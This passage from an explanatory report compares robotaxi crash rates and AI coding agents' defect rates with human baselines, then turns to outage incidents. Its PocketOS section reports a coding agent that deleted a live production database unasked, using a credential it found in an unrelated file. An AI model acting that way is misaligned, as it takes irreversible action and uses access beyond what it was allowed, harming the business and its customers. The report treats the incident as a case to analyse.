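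The companies write the accounts and leave things out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person test to the accounts, then compared its answers with the separate data fields on the same forms. The model judged the crash not reportable, and the account didn't mention the injury, police or airbag, in 7.5% of injury crashes, 46% of crashes in which the form named a police agency, and 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag, respectively. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting every deployment in the data, but other omissions could have led them to miss some of Waymo's reportable crashes. For Waymo's true rate to be as high as the human rate, they would have had to miss two out of every three.

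The researchers judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in only five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five. Counting only those would reduce the gross count to 10 or fewer. But the human figures also include crashes that the driver didn't cause, so excluding such crashes only for robotaxis would be unfair to human drivers.

Rear-end crashes show the difference in driving more directly. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, compared with about 22 times expected for human drivers. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 13 times, also against about 22 expected, but chance could explain that smaller gap. Jang found a similar imbalance across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with a ratio of one to one for human drivers.

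### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers mostly use clear markers of harm instead of reading accounts of crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and the rate of single-vehicle injury crashes was also significantly lower. In Jang's comparison, which needs no mileage data, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path likewise make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

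Waymo has since updated the figures using largely the same method. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, which are enough to calculate the expected and actual counts. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12%, so human drivers would be expected to have about 1,024 (841 ÷ 0.8212) over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 183.

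| Outcome | Waymo crashes (gross) | Expected human crashes | Net | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −841 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −357 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −55 | −95% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some crashes twice. Much of the reduction came at intersections, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles against 404 expected. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected. Rear-end crashes had the smallest reduction among the large groups, with 88 against 169 expected, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The overall reduction has persisted as the fleet has grown. In March 2026, after just over 170 million miles, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put it at 82% for injury crashes and 92% for those with serious or fatal injuries.

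Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers. It replies that companies must report the crashes by law, that NHTSA can investigate gaps, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study also provides evidence from outside the company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said the study confirmed the company's earlier analyses. The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, though, because it uses Waymo's own mileage figure. For the human and robotaxi crash rates to be equal, Waymo would have to have driven fewer than 16 million miles and reported 50 million, which is hard to believe.

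The human baseline is a more serious source of doubt. Waymo raises the human count of injury crashes to correct for under-reporting. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%.

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its San Francisco baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two baselines are nearly equal without that correction. Geography probably explains much of the San Francisco difference, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the denser city.

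Waymo's baseline is probably closer to the driving its cars replaced, so the 35% reduction that IIHS found in San Francisco is probably too low. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected under Waymo's method. Using the IIHS rate for that city, scaled up for unreported crashes, lowers the expected total to about 625 and the overall reduction to 71%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes in every city lowers the reduction to 57%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers under all of these assumptions.

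### Insurance claims

Insurance claims give a separate measure, because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, has worked with Waymo to compare liability claims (claims other people make for damage or injury) against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. Waymo reports results from two studies. The first, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The second, covering about 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

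The second study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, because Waymo's fleet is new and new cars have better safety equipment. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

The number of claims can differ from the number of crashes because a small dent may lead to no claim, while one crash can lead to several. Liability also depends on fault, so a fleet that other drivers often hit from behind will look better in liability claims than in crash counts. This makes claims a closer match to the accidents the agent causes. However, the percentages measure how many claims people made, not how much insurers paid. Waymo also helped produce both studies.

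### Empty cars, slow streets and average drivers

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, such as on the way to the next passenger, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 led to an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with someone inside. Jang measured the effect across operators, among crashes that passed a severity test. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger on board. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash hurt someone.

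This weakens the injury figures but does not overturn them. If all 64 Waymo crashes had caused harm as often as those with someone inside, about 29 would have led to an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with about 85 at the human rate. Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seat is occupied. Its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. Empty cars also reduce harm because they have no occupants to injure, although this is not evidence of better driving.

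The estimate of 203 assumes that people would have driven all of Waymo's 50 million miles, but empty trips can add traffic. Waymo argues that its cars would have to raise total traffic by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates its case, because at the crash rate in the IIHS study, a robotaxi would have to drive more than three miles for each human mile it replaced before crashes increased. A fleet that replaced only half as many miles as it drove would still prevent crashes, but the net count for the IIHS period would be about −37 instead of −139.

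Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of both sides of the comparison because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period. In the police data, 22% of human drivers' crashes happened on freeways. Leaving these out doesn't bias the result for city streets, but the result doesn't measure safety on freeways. Waymo now has some freeway miles, though too few for a separate freeway comparison.

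Even off the freeways, Waymo's driving doesn't fully match the human driving it is compared with. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo probably did more of its driving where crashes are mild. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that it also drove more at hours when crash rates are higher. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit and hour for both groups, so it is unclear how far these differences cancel out. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow.

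All of these studies also use the average driver as the baseline. Goodall's "model" driver, who has a third fewer crashes, can serve as a rough, stricter baseline. With that driver, the expected number of crashes would fall from 203 to about 135, and Waymo's 64 would still be 53% lower.

Professional drivers would be another demanding baseline, but Waymo says no public data cover professional drivers' crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) includes a comparison with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services in San Francisco, but at that time Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles from its pilot there.

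### Too few miles to count deaths

The Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied involved no deaths, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. The human rate in their data implies only about 1.1 fatal crash involvements in 50 million miles, so Waymo's cars would have had a one-in-three chance of being in none even if they were exactly as deadly.

At the same human rate, the 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026 would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too low for a reliable comparison. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three confirmed crashes were fatal, though Waymo leaves a case out until it has the police report. The difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger,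 with three crashes against the 58 expected at the human rate, and a system that prevents most serious injuries will probably prevent many deaths too. It could still have rare failures that kill people in ways human drivers seldom do, and ruling that out will require more miles.

RAND's model of early deployment, which Waymo cites in its own defense, calculates the number of lives saved. No one has yet measured that number directly, even for Waymo, the operator with the most data.

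### Harm without a crash

A stopped robotaxi can cause harm without hitting anything. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). The agency wanted changes by the end of that month (KFBK News Radio, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). First responders in San Francisco complained of blocked routes and slower response times, and a city supervisor called for fines (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Texas is introducing licenses and mandatory emergency response plans after similar incidents (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

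If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by five minutes and the patient dies, crash data won't include the death. Waymo responds to concerns about its cars stopping in the road by saying that its figures include any collision with a stopped car, which is true but doesn't account for harm from delays. A gross accident cost should include that harm. Human drivers also block emergency vehicles, so calculating the net cost would require knowing how often they do.

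Such delays would cancel out Waymo's advantage only if they did as much harm as 55 serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles. That would be a lot of harm from blocked roads, but the only way to be sure is to count delays per million miles for both robotaxis and human drivers. The same count is needed for collisions that a robotaxi provokes between other vehicles without being hit itself. Waymo excludes these to match the police data, which list only the vehicles that made contact.

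### Companies that publish no mileage

All of these crash rates are Waymo's. The IIHS researchers also found 10 reportable crashes involving Zoox, 10 involving other companies, and 50 involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. They could not calculate crash rates for these companies. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

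Other robotaxi companies may not be as safe as Waymo. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage than one with a bad record. Cruise's cars were the main or possible main contributor in 22% of their driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's. In 2023, a Cruise car also dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. This evidence doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often than human drivers, because its crash rate could be high or low depending on the missing mileage.

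Jang's method compares only the mix of crashes, so it can cover every operator but cannot show whether an operator has too many crashes. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require operators to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised cars. They also call their own method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every crash account as fleets grow. Waymo supports a common reporting standard that would include airbag deployments and an injury scale.

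### Why driving is easier to measure than other agent work

Miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure for both robotaxis and human drivers, but other agent work seldom has such a unit. If an agent answered 500 customer emails while staff handled the 50 difficult ones, an error rate per email would compare two different jobs. Miles also vary in difficulty, but researchers can match them by city and road type because transport agencies already publish traffic data broken down that way.

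Driving also has an outside record of harm. A crash is usually obvious at once, somebody else often has a reason to report it, and police and insurers record it whether or not the car's owner wants them to. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for a year, and the firm that finds it can correct it quietly. Accounting agents have no equivalent of the federal crash-reporting order, and police records provide no baseline for the accountants they replace. Researchers can also use national surveys to estimate how many crashes by human drivers are missing from the records, while few offices could estimate how many of their staff's mistakes were never found.

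Software development shares some of these advantages. Programmers log every change to their code, including who or what made it and whether someone later removed it, so agents and people leave similar records. But the log seldom includes how much a faulty change harmed the program's users, whereas a crash report at least includes whether anyone was hurt.

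## Do AI coding agents introduce more defects than human programmers?

Most studies cover code from 2025. In that code, AI agents' changes needed a repair somewhat more often than human programmers' changes did, but projects didn't have to remove the agents' changes more often overall. Results also varied by agent and task. Few researchers have compared code from 2026 yet.

Programmers record changes to code in commits. A pull request proposes one or more commits to a project so that others can review them before anyone merges them into the shared code. A revert removes a change after merging, usually because it caused a problem. Several of the studies below use AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub up to August 1, 2025. The agents are Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. AIDev also includes a much smaller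 sample of human pull requests.

### What each measure catches and misses

*Review findings* are problems that a reviewer or a checking program spots in a proposed change. They are common, but many concern style, and the programmer can fix them before merging. Fixing them adds to the checking cost.

Tests catch some errors before the code is committed. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the full working record of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude models. In 14.3% of the cases in which Claude generated code, the program's tests caught an error at this stage. These errors never reached users, and a study of only the commits would miss them.

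*Follow-up fixes* are changes that repair an earlier change. They are a more direct sign of harm than review findings, because the faulty code was already part of the project. Counting them misses bugs that nobody has noticed and repairs that programmers include in larger changes.

Reverts tend to indicate more serious problems, since the team chose to remove the whole change. But teams may also revert working code because their plans have changed, and they fix many bugs by writing new code instead.

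*Breaking changes* alter a part of a program that other code may rely on, for example by renaming a function or removing one of its inputs. Software can find them by comparing the code before and after a change, without waiting for a failure. However, some are deliberate, and renaming a function that nobody else uses does no harm.

*SZZ* is a method for tracing a bug back to the change that caused it. It starts with a commit that fixed a bug, which researchers usually recognize by words such as "fix" or "crash" in its description. It then finds the earlier commit that last wrote the lines the fix altered or deleted, and treats that commit as the cause of the bug. The method is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) extends it by using several AI agents to find the commits behind security vulnerabilities.

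SZZ often attributes a bug to the wrong commit. If one programmer writes a faulty line and another later changes only its indentation, SZZ attributes the bug to the second programmer. If the bug was a missing check and the fix only adds lines, SZZ has no old line to trace. It also misses any bug that nobody has fixed yet.

None of these measures accounts for severity. A revert counts once whether the change misplaced a button or stopped customers from paying, so the studies can compare error rates, or something close to them, but not costs.

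### Studies that favor human programmers

The most careful comparison of agents and people in the same projects favors people. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from popular GitHub projects and searched for later pull requests that fixed them. A later pull request counted as a candidate if it was merged within 30 days, was labeled as a fix in the AIDev dataset, and changed at least one of the same files. Because two changes to the same file may be unrelated, two of the researchers checked by hand whether 50 of the pairs were related, and a language model classified the rest. One of the two then checked a sample of the model's answers and found that 90% of the fixes it had accepted were real, for both agents and people.

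In the first half of 2025, 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human pull requests (2.34%). At the human rate, about 47 of the agent pull requests would have needed a fix, 27 fewer than did. In the 218 projects that had both kinds, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true difference could be slight, because the lower end of the interval is close to 1.

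The difference might also come partly from how people work with agents. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% were opened by the same agent that made the change. Someone using an agent can easily have it open a separate pull request for each small repair, while someone working without one might include the repair in their next piece of work, where this method would miss it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the same search to both groups, but it would still miss more of the human fixes if people working without agents more often combine repairs with other work.

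CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found a similar ratio at an earlier stage. The company compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI authorship with 150 that did not. It counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the first group, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the second. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

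CodeRabbit's findings are weaker evidence than the follow-up fixes. The company sells AI code review, so it benefits if customers worry about AI code. It assumed that pull requests without signs of AI were written by humans, which it acknowledges it can't guarantee. It also reports issues per pull request, which makes a group with longer pull requests look worse. The issues were found in review, so the ratio doesn't show how many later caused problems.

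### Studies that find parity or favor agents

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses SZZ to compare 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones, all from Python projects. The study divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods and matched the two groups within each period. In all four, a smaller share of agent pull requests contained a commit that SZZ identified as introducing a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was very small.

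SZZ can show no difference between agents and people even when there is one, because it makes many errors. According to the study, an earlier test of the software it used found that only 39% of the commits the software flagged had caused a bug, and that it flagged only 67% of those that had. Suppose that, out of 1,000 changes each, agents introduce 60 bugs and people 40. At those rates, SZZ would find about 40 and 27 of them, but it would also flag a total of about 105 changes that caused no bug. If these were split equally between the two groups, the counts would be about 93 and 79. Agents would then seem only 17% worse when they were really 50% worse, and samples of 2,275 would be too small to tell that difference from chance. The study is good evidence that agents were not several times worse than people, but it can't rule out a gap like the one in follow-up fixes.

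Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories (the stores that hold a project's code and history) and compared agents' commits with human commits in the same projects. Revert rates differed by agent:

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
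| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

They suggest that OpenHands may do worse because people often use it in new projects, where they try things out and discard them.

Their second test, a simplified form of SZZ, makes agents look much better than it should. For each bug fix by a human, they checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made it only 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict. The ratios for OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56. But the test leaves out bugs that an agent fixed, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people made 27% of the fixes to agents' changes, compared with 89% of the fixes to human changes. If that pattern held here too, an agent as error-prone as its human colleagues would have a ratio between about 0.3 and 0.5, as long as it wrote no more than half of the commits. Low ratios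 are therefore what one would expect even if agents and people were equally error-prone.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed AIDev pull requests for 90 days after merging. A revert followed 11.5% of human pull requests, compared with 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. The five agents had a combined rate of about 7.7%, but Codex accounts for three quarters of their pull requests. The other four had a combined rate of about 13%, slightly above the human rate.

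Kraishan also searched the new code for patterns that often lead to security holes, such as passwords written directly into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, though its pull requests were also far longer than the others. A match is only a warning sign and doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

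The largest difference in favor of agents is in breaking changes. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checked changes to individual Python files from AIDev projects against 17 patterns that can break other code. It found a match in 3.45% of agents' file changes and 7.40% of humans'. At least one match appeared in 11.3% of agent pull requests and 21.18% of human ones.

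The average hides a reversal between kinds of work. Refactoring means reorganizing code without altering what it does, and chores are routine upkeep.

| Task | Agents | Humans | Net breaking changes per 10,000 file changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% | −485 |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% | −263 |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% | +322 |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% | +236 |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% | +440 |

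By this measure, a company that used agents to build features would have fewer breaking changes than before, and one that used them for maintenance would have more. The increase makes sense for refactoring, which requires knowing what other code depends on the part being reorganized. But the checks looked only at the form of the code, so the breaking changes they counted may include deliberate ones and changes to functions nobody used.

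### Google's study of code in production

The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from Google researchers. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools recorded whether a person or an AI system produced each piece of text as it was written, so the researchers didn't have to guess at authorship afterward. The changes cover all programming languages, but the quality comparisons concern only C++, a language common in software that has to run fast.

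| Outcome in C++ | AI code relative to human code |
|---|---|
| Reverts | about 0.9 |
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Memory and similar errors found by automatic checks | about 1.3 |
| Review comments that block submission | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Time to merge | 1.19 |

A build failure means that the company's systems could not turn the changed code into a working program. Most of the extra problems with AI code therefore appeared while programmers were still working on it and automatic checks were still running. After that, the company reverted it slightly less often than human code. In the net formula, AI code thus had a higher checking cost than human code but, as far as reverts measure it, a slightly lower accident rate.

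These ratios don't adjust for the size of the changes, and AI changes were much larger. The median AI change affected 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change. AI changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking comments per change, but dividing by the ratio of the median sizes suggests they drew only about 0.7 times as many per line. It isn't clear which figure is better, because the per-line comparison is fairer if the AI systems did more work in each change but understates their problems if they used more lines for the same work.

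The computing resources used by AI code also grew faster. Over the year, the compute use of functions written mostly by AI grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level, also compared with 1.25. Relative to where each group began, the AI-written functions therefore ended up using about 5% more compute and 8% more memory. A likely reason is that AI code contained about twice as many loops and made less use of the company's shared libraries, which specialists have optimized.

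A slow function costs the company a little more each time it runs, but nobody files an incident report about it, and a count of reverts leaves that cost out. On a small scale, the cost may also exceed the savings from fewer reverts, though nobody has estimated those savings. The researchers tested one remedy by having a coding agent rewrite 50 functions. When they told it which inefficiencies to avoid, automatic warnings about efficiency fell from 1.26 to 1.12 per function, so at least some of the waste is easy to prevent.

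The study is large, but its evidence about agents is less direct because it groups them with tools that just complete the line a programmer is typing. It also mixes several generations of models. AI's share of the company's code rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026, so the work that people still did by hand at the end may have differed from what they did at the start.

### Why the studies disagree

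| Study | Period of the code | Outcome | Agents relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | up to December 2025 | Review findings per pull request | 1.7 |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | December 2024 to June 2025 | Verified fix within 30 days | 1.6 |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | late 2024 to November 2025 | Blamed for a bug by SZZ | equal or slightly lower |
| Tran and colleagues | April 2025 to April 2026 | Reverts | 0.9 |
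| Khosravani and Mockus | 2024 to late 2025 | Reverts | 0.2 to 1.3, by agent |
| Kraishan | December 2024 to July 2025 | Reverts within 90 days | 0.5 to 1.3, by agent |
| Ferdous and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | Breaking changes per changed file | 0.5 |

Codex's results show how much the choice of outcome and comparison group matters. Among the agents with more than a few hundred pull requests, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes (5.5%) in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, yet it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's. Both studies used AIDev pull requests from about the same months. Codex may have made many small errors that were easier to fix than to revert.

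The two studies also chose their comparison groups differently. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people inside the same projects. Kraishan's human pull requests all come from 810 projects that agents also worked on, but at least 58% of the agent pull requests in the revert comparison come from other projects. If those other projects revert changes less often, whether a person or an agent wrote them, Codex would look safer than it is. Where the two studies conflict, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison within projects deserves more weight.

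Differences between older and newer agents limit what all of these studies can show about current agents, though they can't explain why studies of the same months disagree. Leith notes that the first model to solve more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software problems, appeared in November 2025. Nearly all of the code in the studies of public projects is older than that. The evidence on later models comes from the last part of Google's data and from a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). That company doubled its output of pull requests, and reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat while the share written by AI rose to about 90% by April 2026.

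People choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they keep the hard ones for themselves, the agent will look safer than it is. An agent's mix of tasks can also differ between the sources researchers study. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of the commits it made directly. A study of pull requests and a study of commits can therefore reach different conclusions about Devin and both be correct.

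Difficulty also matters within a project. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent pull requests with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a verified fix. Pull requests that take many attempts are probably harder. None of the studies could assign the same task at random to an agent and a person.

**Change size.** In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52. A larger change has more room for errors, which may be why so many of Claude Code's pull requests contained a risky security pattern. In the breaking-change study, the human pull requests were larger, with about 36 changed files each compared with about five for agents, counting a file again for every commit that touched it. This probably explains part of the gap between 21% and 11% of pull requests, though the rates per changed file don't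 have the same problem.

The weighting of large changes can decide a result. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked nearly 650,000 lines of merged code from AIDev projects until the end of 2025 to measure how soon someone altered them. When every pull request counted equally, people altered agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither weighting supports the idea that people have to rewrite agents' code unusually soon. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agents' code, compared with 32.5% for human code.

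Reverts, follow-up fixes and SZZ mostly measure defects in code that somebody has already accepted. In Kraishan's sample, projects merged 76% of human pull requests, 83% of Codex's, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. If reviewers turned away the worst of Devin's and Copilot's work, the error rates of the merged code reflect the reviewers' skill as well as the agents'. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of error. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent. They cite another in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review, so review is a weaker filter in some projects than the merge rates suggest.

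Given these explanations, merged changes from the agents of 2025 probably needed small repairs more often than human changes did, perhaps 50% more often. There is no good evidence that they caused more of the serious problems that lead to reverts, though Devin is an exception in Kraishan's data and OpenHands is an exception in Khosravani and Mockus's. The breaking-change results are a reason to expect agents to do worse than average on upkeep and refactoring.

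### How reliable is the human baseline?

The human error rate in these studies ranges from under 1% to 21%. Between 0.9% and 1.6% of human commits were reverted, 2.3% of human pull requests needed a verified fix, 11.5% were followed by a revert in Kraishan's count, and 21% contained a potential breaking change. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the studies define an error. Kraishan counted any revert within 90 days that touched a pull request's main file, which would include reverts of other people's changes to that file. Comparing an agent's rate from one study with a human rate from another could therefore produce almost any net result.

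Companies that haven't measured their human programmers' defects may use published averages instead. Two common measures are *defect density*, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code, and *change failure rate*, the share of releases that cause a problem in live use and need an urgent repair. Change failure rate is closer to a measure of accidents because it counts problems that users have already run into. But a company that releases many tiny updates will have a lower rate than one that releases the same code in a few large updates, even if its programmers make as many mistakes.

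Defect density depends heavily on what counts as a defect. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), automatic checking programs found at least one problem in 55% of human-written Python samples. These programs read code without running it and flag anything that looks suspicious or untidy, so the figure doesn't mean that more than half of human code fails. Of three AI models in the same comparison, one produced more defects in total than the human programmers and two produced fewer.

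In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found that 7.5% to 14.8% of AI assistants' commits, depending on the assistant, introduced at least one problem into the code. Of all the problems, 89% were signs of poor style or structure rather than errors or security holes. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there in the latest version of the code. These are gross figures, so they don't show whether AI assistants introduce more problems than human programmers. To get a net figure, one would have to run the same checks on human commits to the same projects.

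Many of the programmers counted as human in these studies probably also used AI. A tool that suggests code inside a programmer's editor may leave no trace in the project's history. Even for Claude Code, which often adds its name to commits, Khosravani and Mockus found that searching for its own account located only 3.3% of the commits they could identify by all methods. Work attributed to agents can be mislabelled too. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents and found that 67% were entirely the agent's work, 22% were a mixture, 6% were human and the rest were unclear. Mixing up the groups tends to make them look more alike than they are, and it means the baseline is closer to a programmer with AI tools than to one working alone.

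Every human defect rate leaves out the defects that nobody has found. Programmers have long looked for bugs with *fuzzers*, which feed a program large amounts of random or malformed input to make it crash. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study of 8,033 bugs that fuzzers detected. The surge of flaws that AI tools found in existing software in 2026 suggests that earlier counts missed many more. Much of that software dates from before coding agents, so the human defect rates used as a baseline were probably too low.

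Any correction for undiscovered defects has to cover agent code as well as human code. Suppose people have 20 known defects per 1,000 changes and agents have 30, so the net figure (agents minus humans) is +10. If a thorough search finds another 20 in the human code, the human rate rises to 40 and the net figure becomes −10. But if the same search would also double the agents' rate to 60, the true net figure is +20, which is worse for agents than the original +10. Users have also had years to report bugs in old human code, while most agent code is new. A fair comparison would search human and agent code of the same age with the same tools, and allow both the same amount of time for hidden defects to appear.

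## Do agents delete data and cause outages more often than human operators?

Nobody can yet say whether agents delete data and cause outages more often than human operators. Both agents and human engineers have deleted companies' live databases, but no public source shows how many similar jobs either group finished without an accident. The known cases are more useful for judging severity. The damage from a deletion depends heavily on the permissions and backups in place, which a company can change whether it relies on agents or people.

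### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers depend on. The next day, before anyone had recovered the data, founder Jer Crane described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

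The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, it found credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. To do that it needed a token, a kind of password that programs use to send commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

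Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a wrong guess fits the sequence of events and would make the deletion an accident. The agent's use of a token that nobody had given it is closer to cases where agents knowingly work around restrictions.

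Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen, but Railway still had copies and recovered all the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took no more than 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS had been without the data for more than 30 hours by then, so almost all of the delay came from finding out that a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

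The known losses are those 30-odd hours, at least a day of emergency work by Crane and his customers, and whatever business the rental companies lost. Nobody has published a dollar figure. It also mattered that the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once, while the dashboard that people use let them undo a deletion for 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too.

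### Two human accidents of the same kind

GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost part of its production database on January 31, 2017. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that a surge of spam had overloaded the database and stopped it from copying itself to a second server. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer trying to restart the copying ran a command to delete the database directory on the primary server, mistaking it for the second one. The engineer noticed and stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone.

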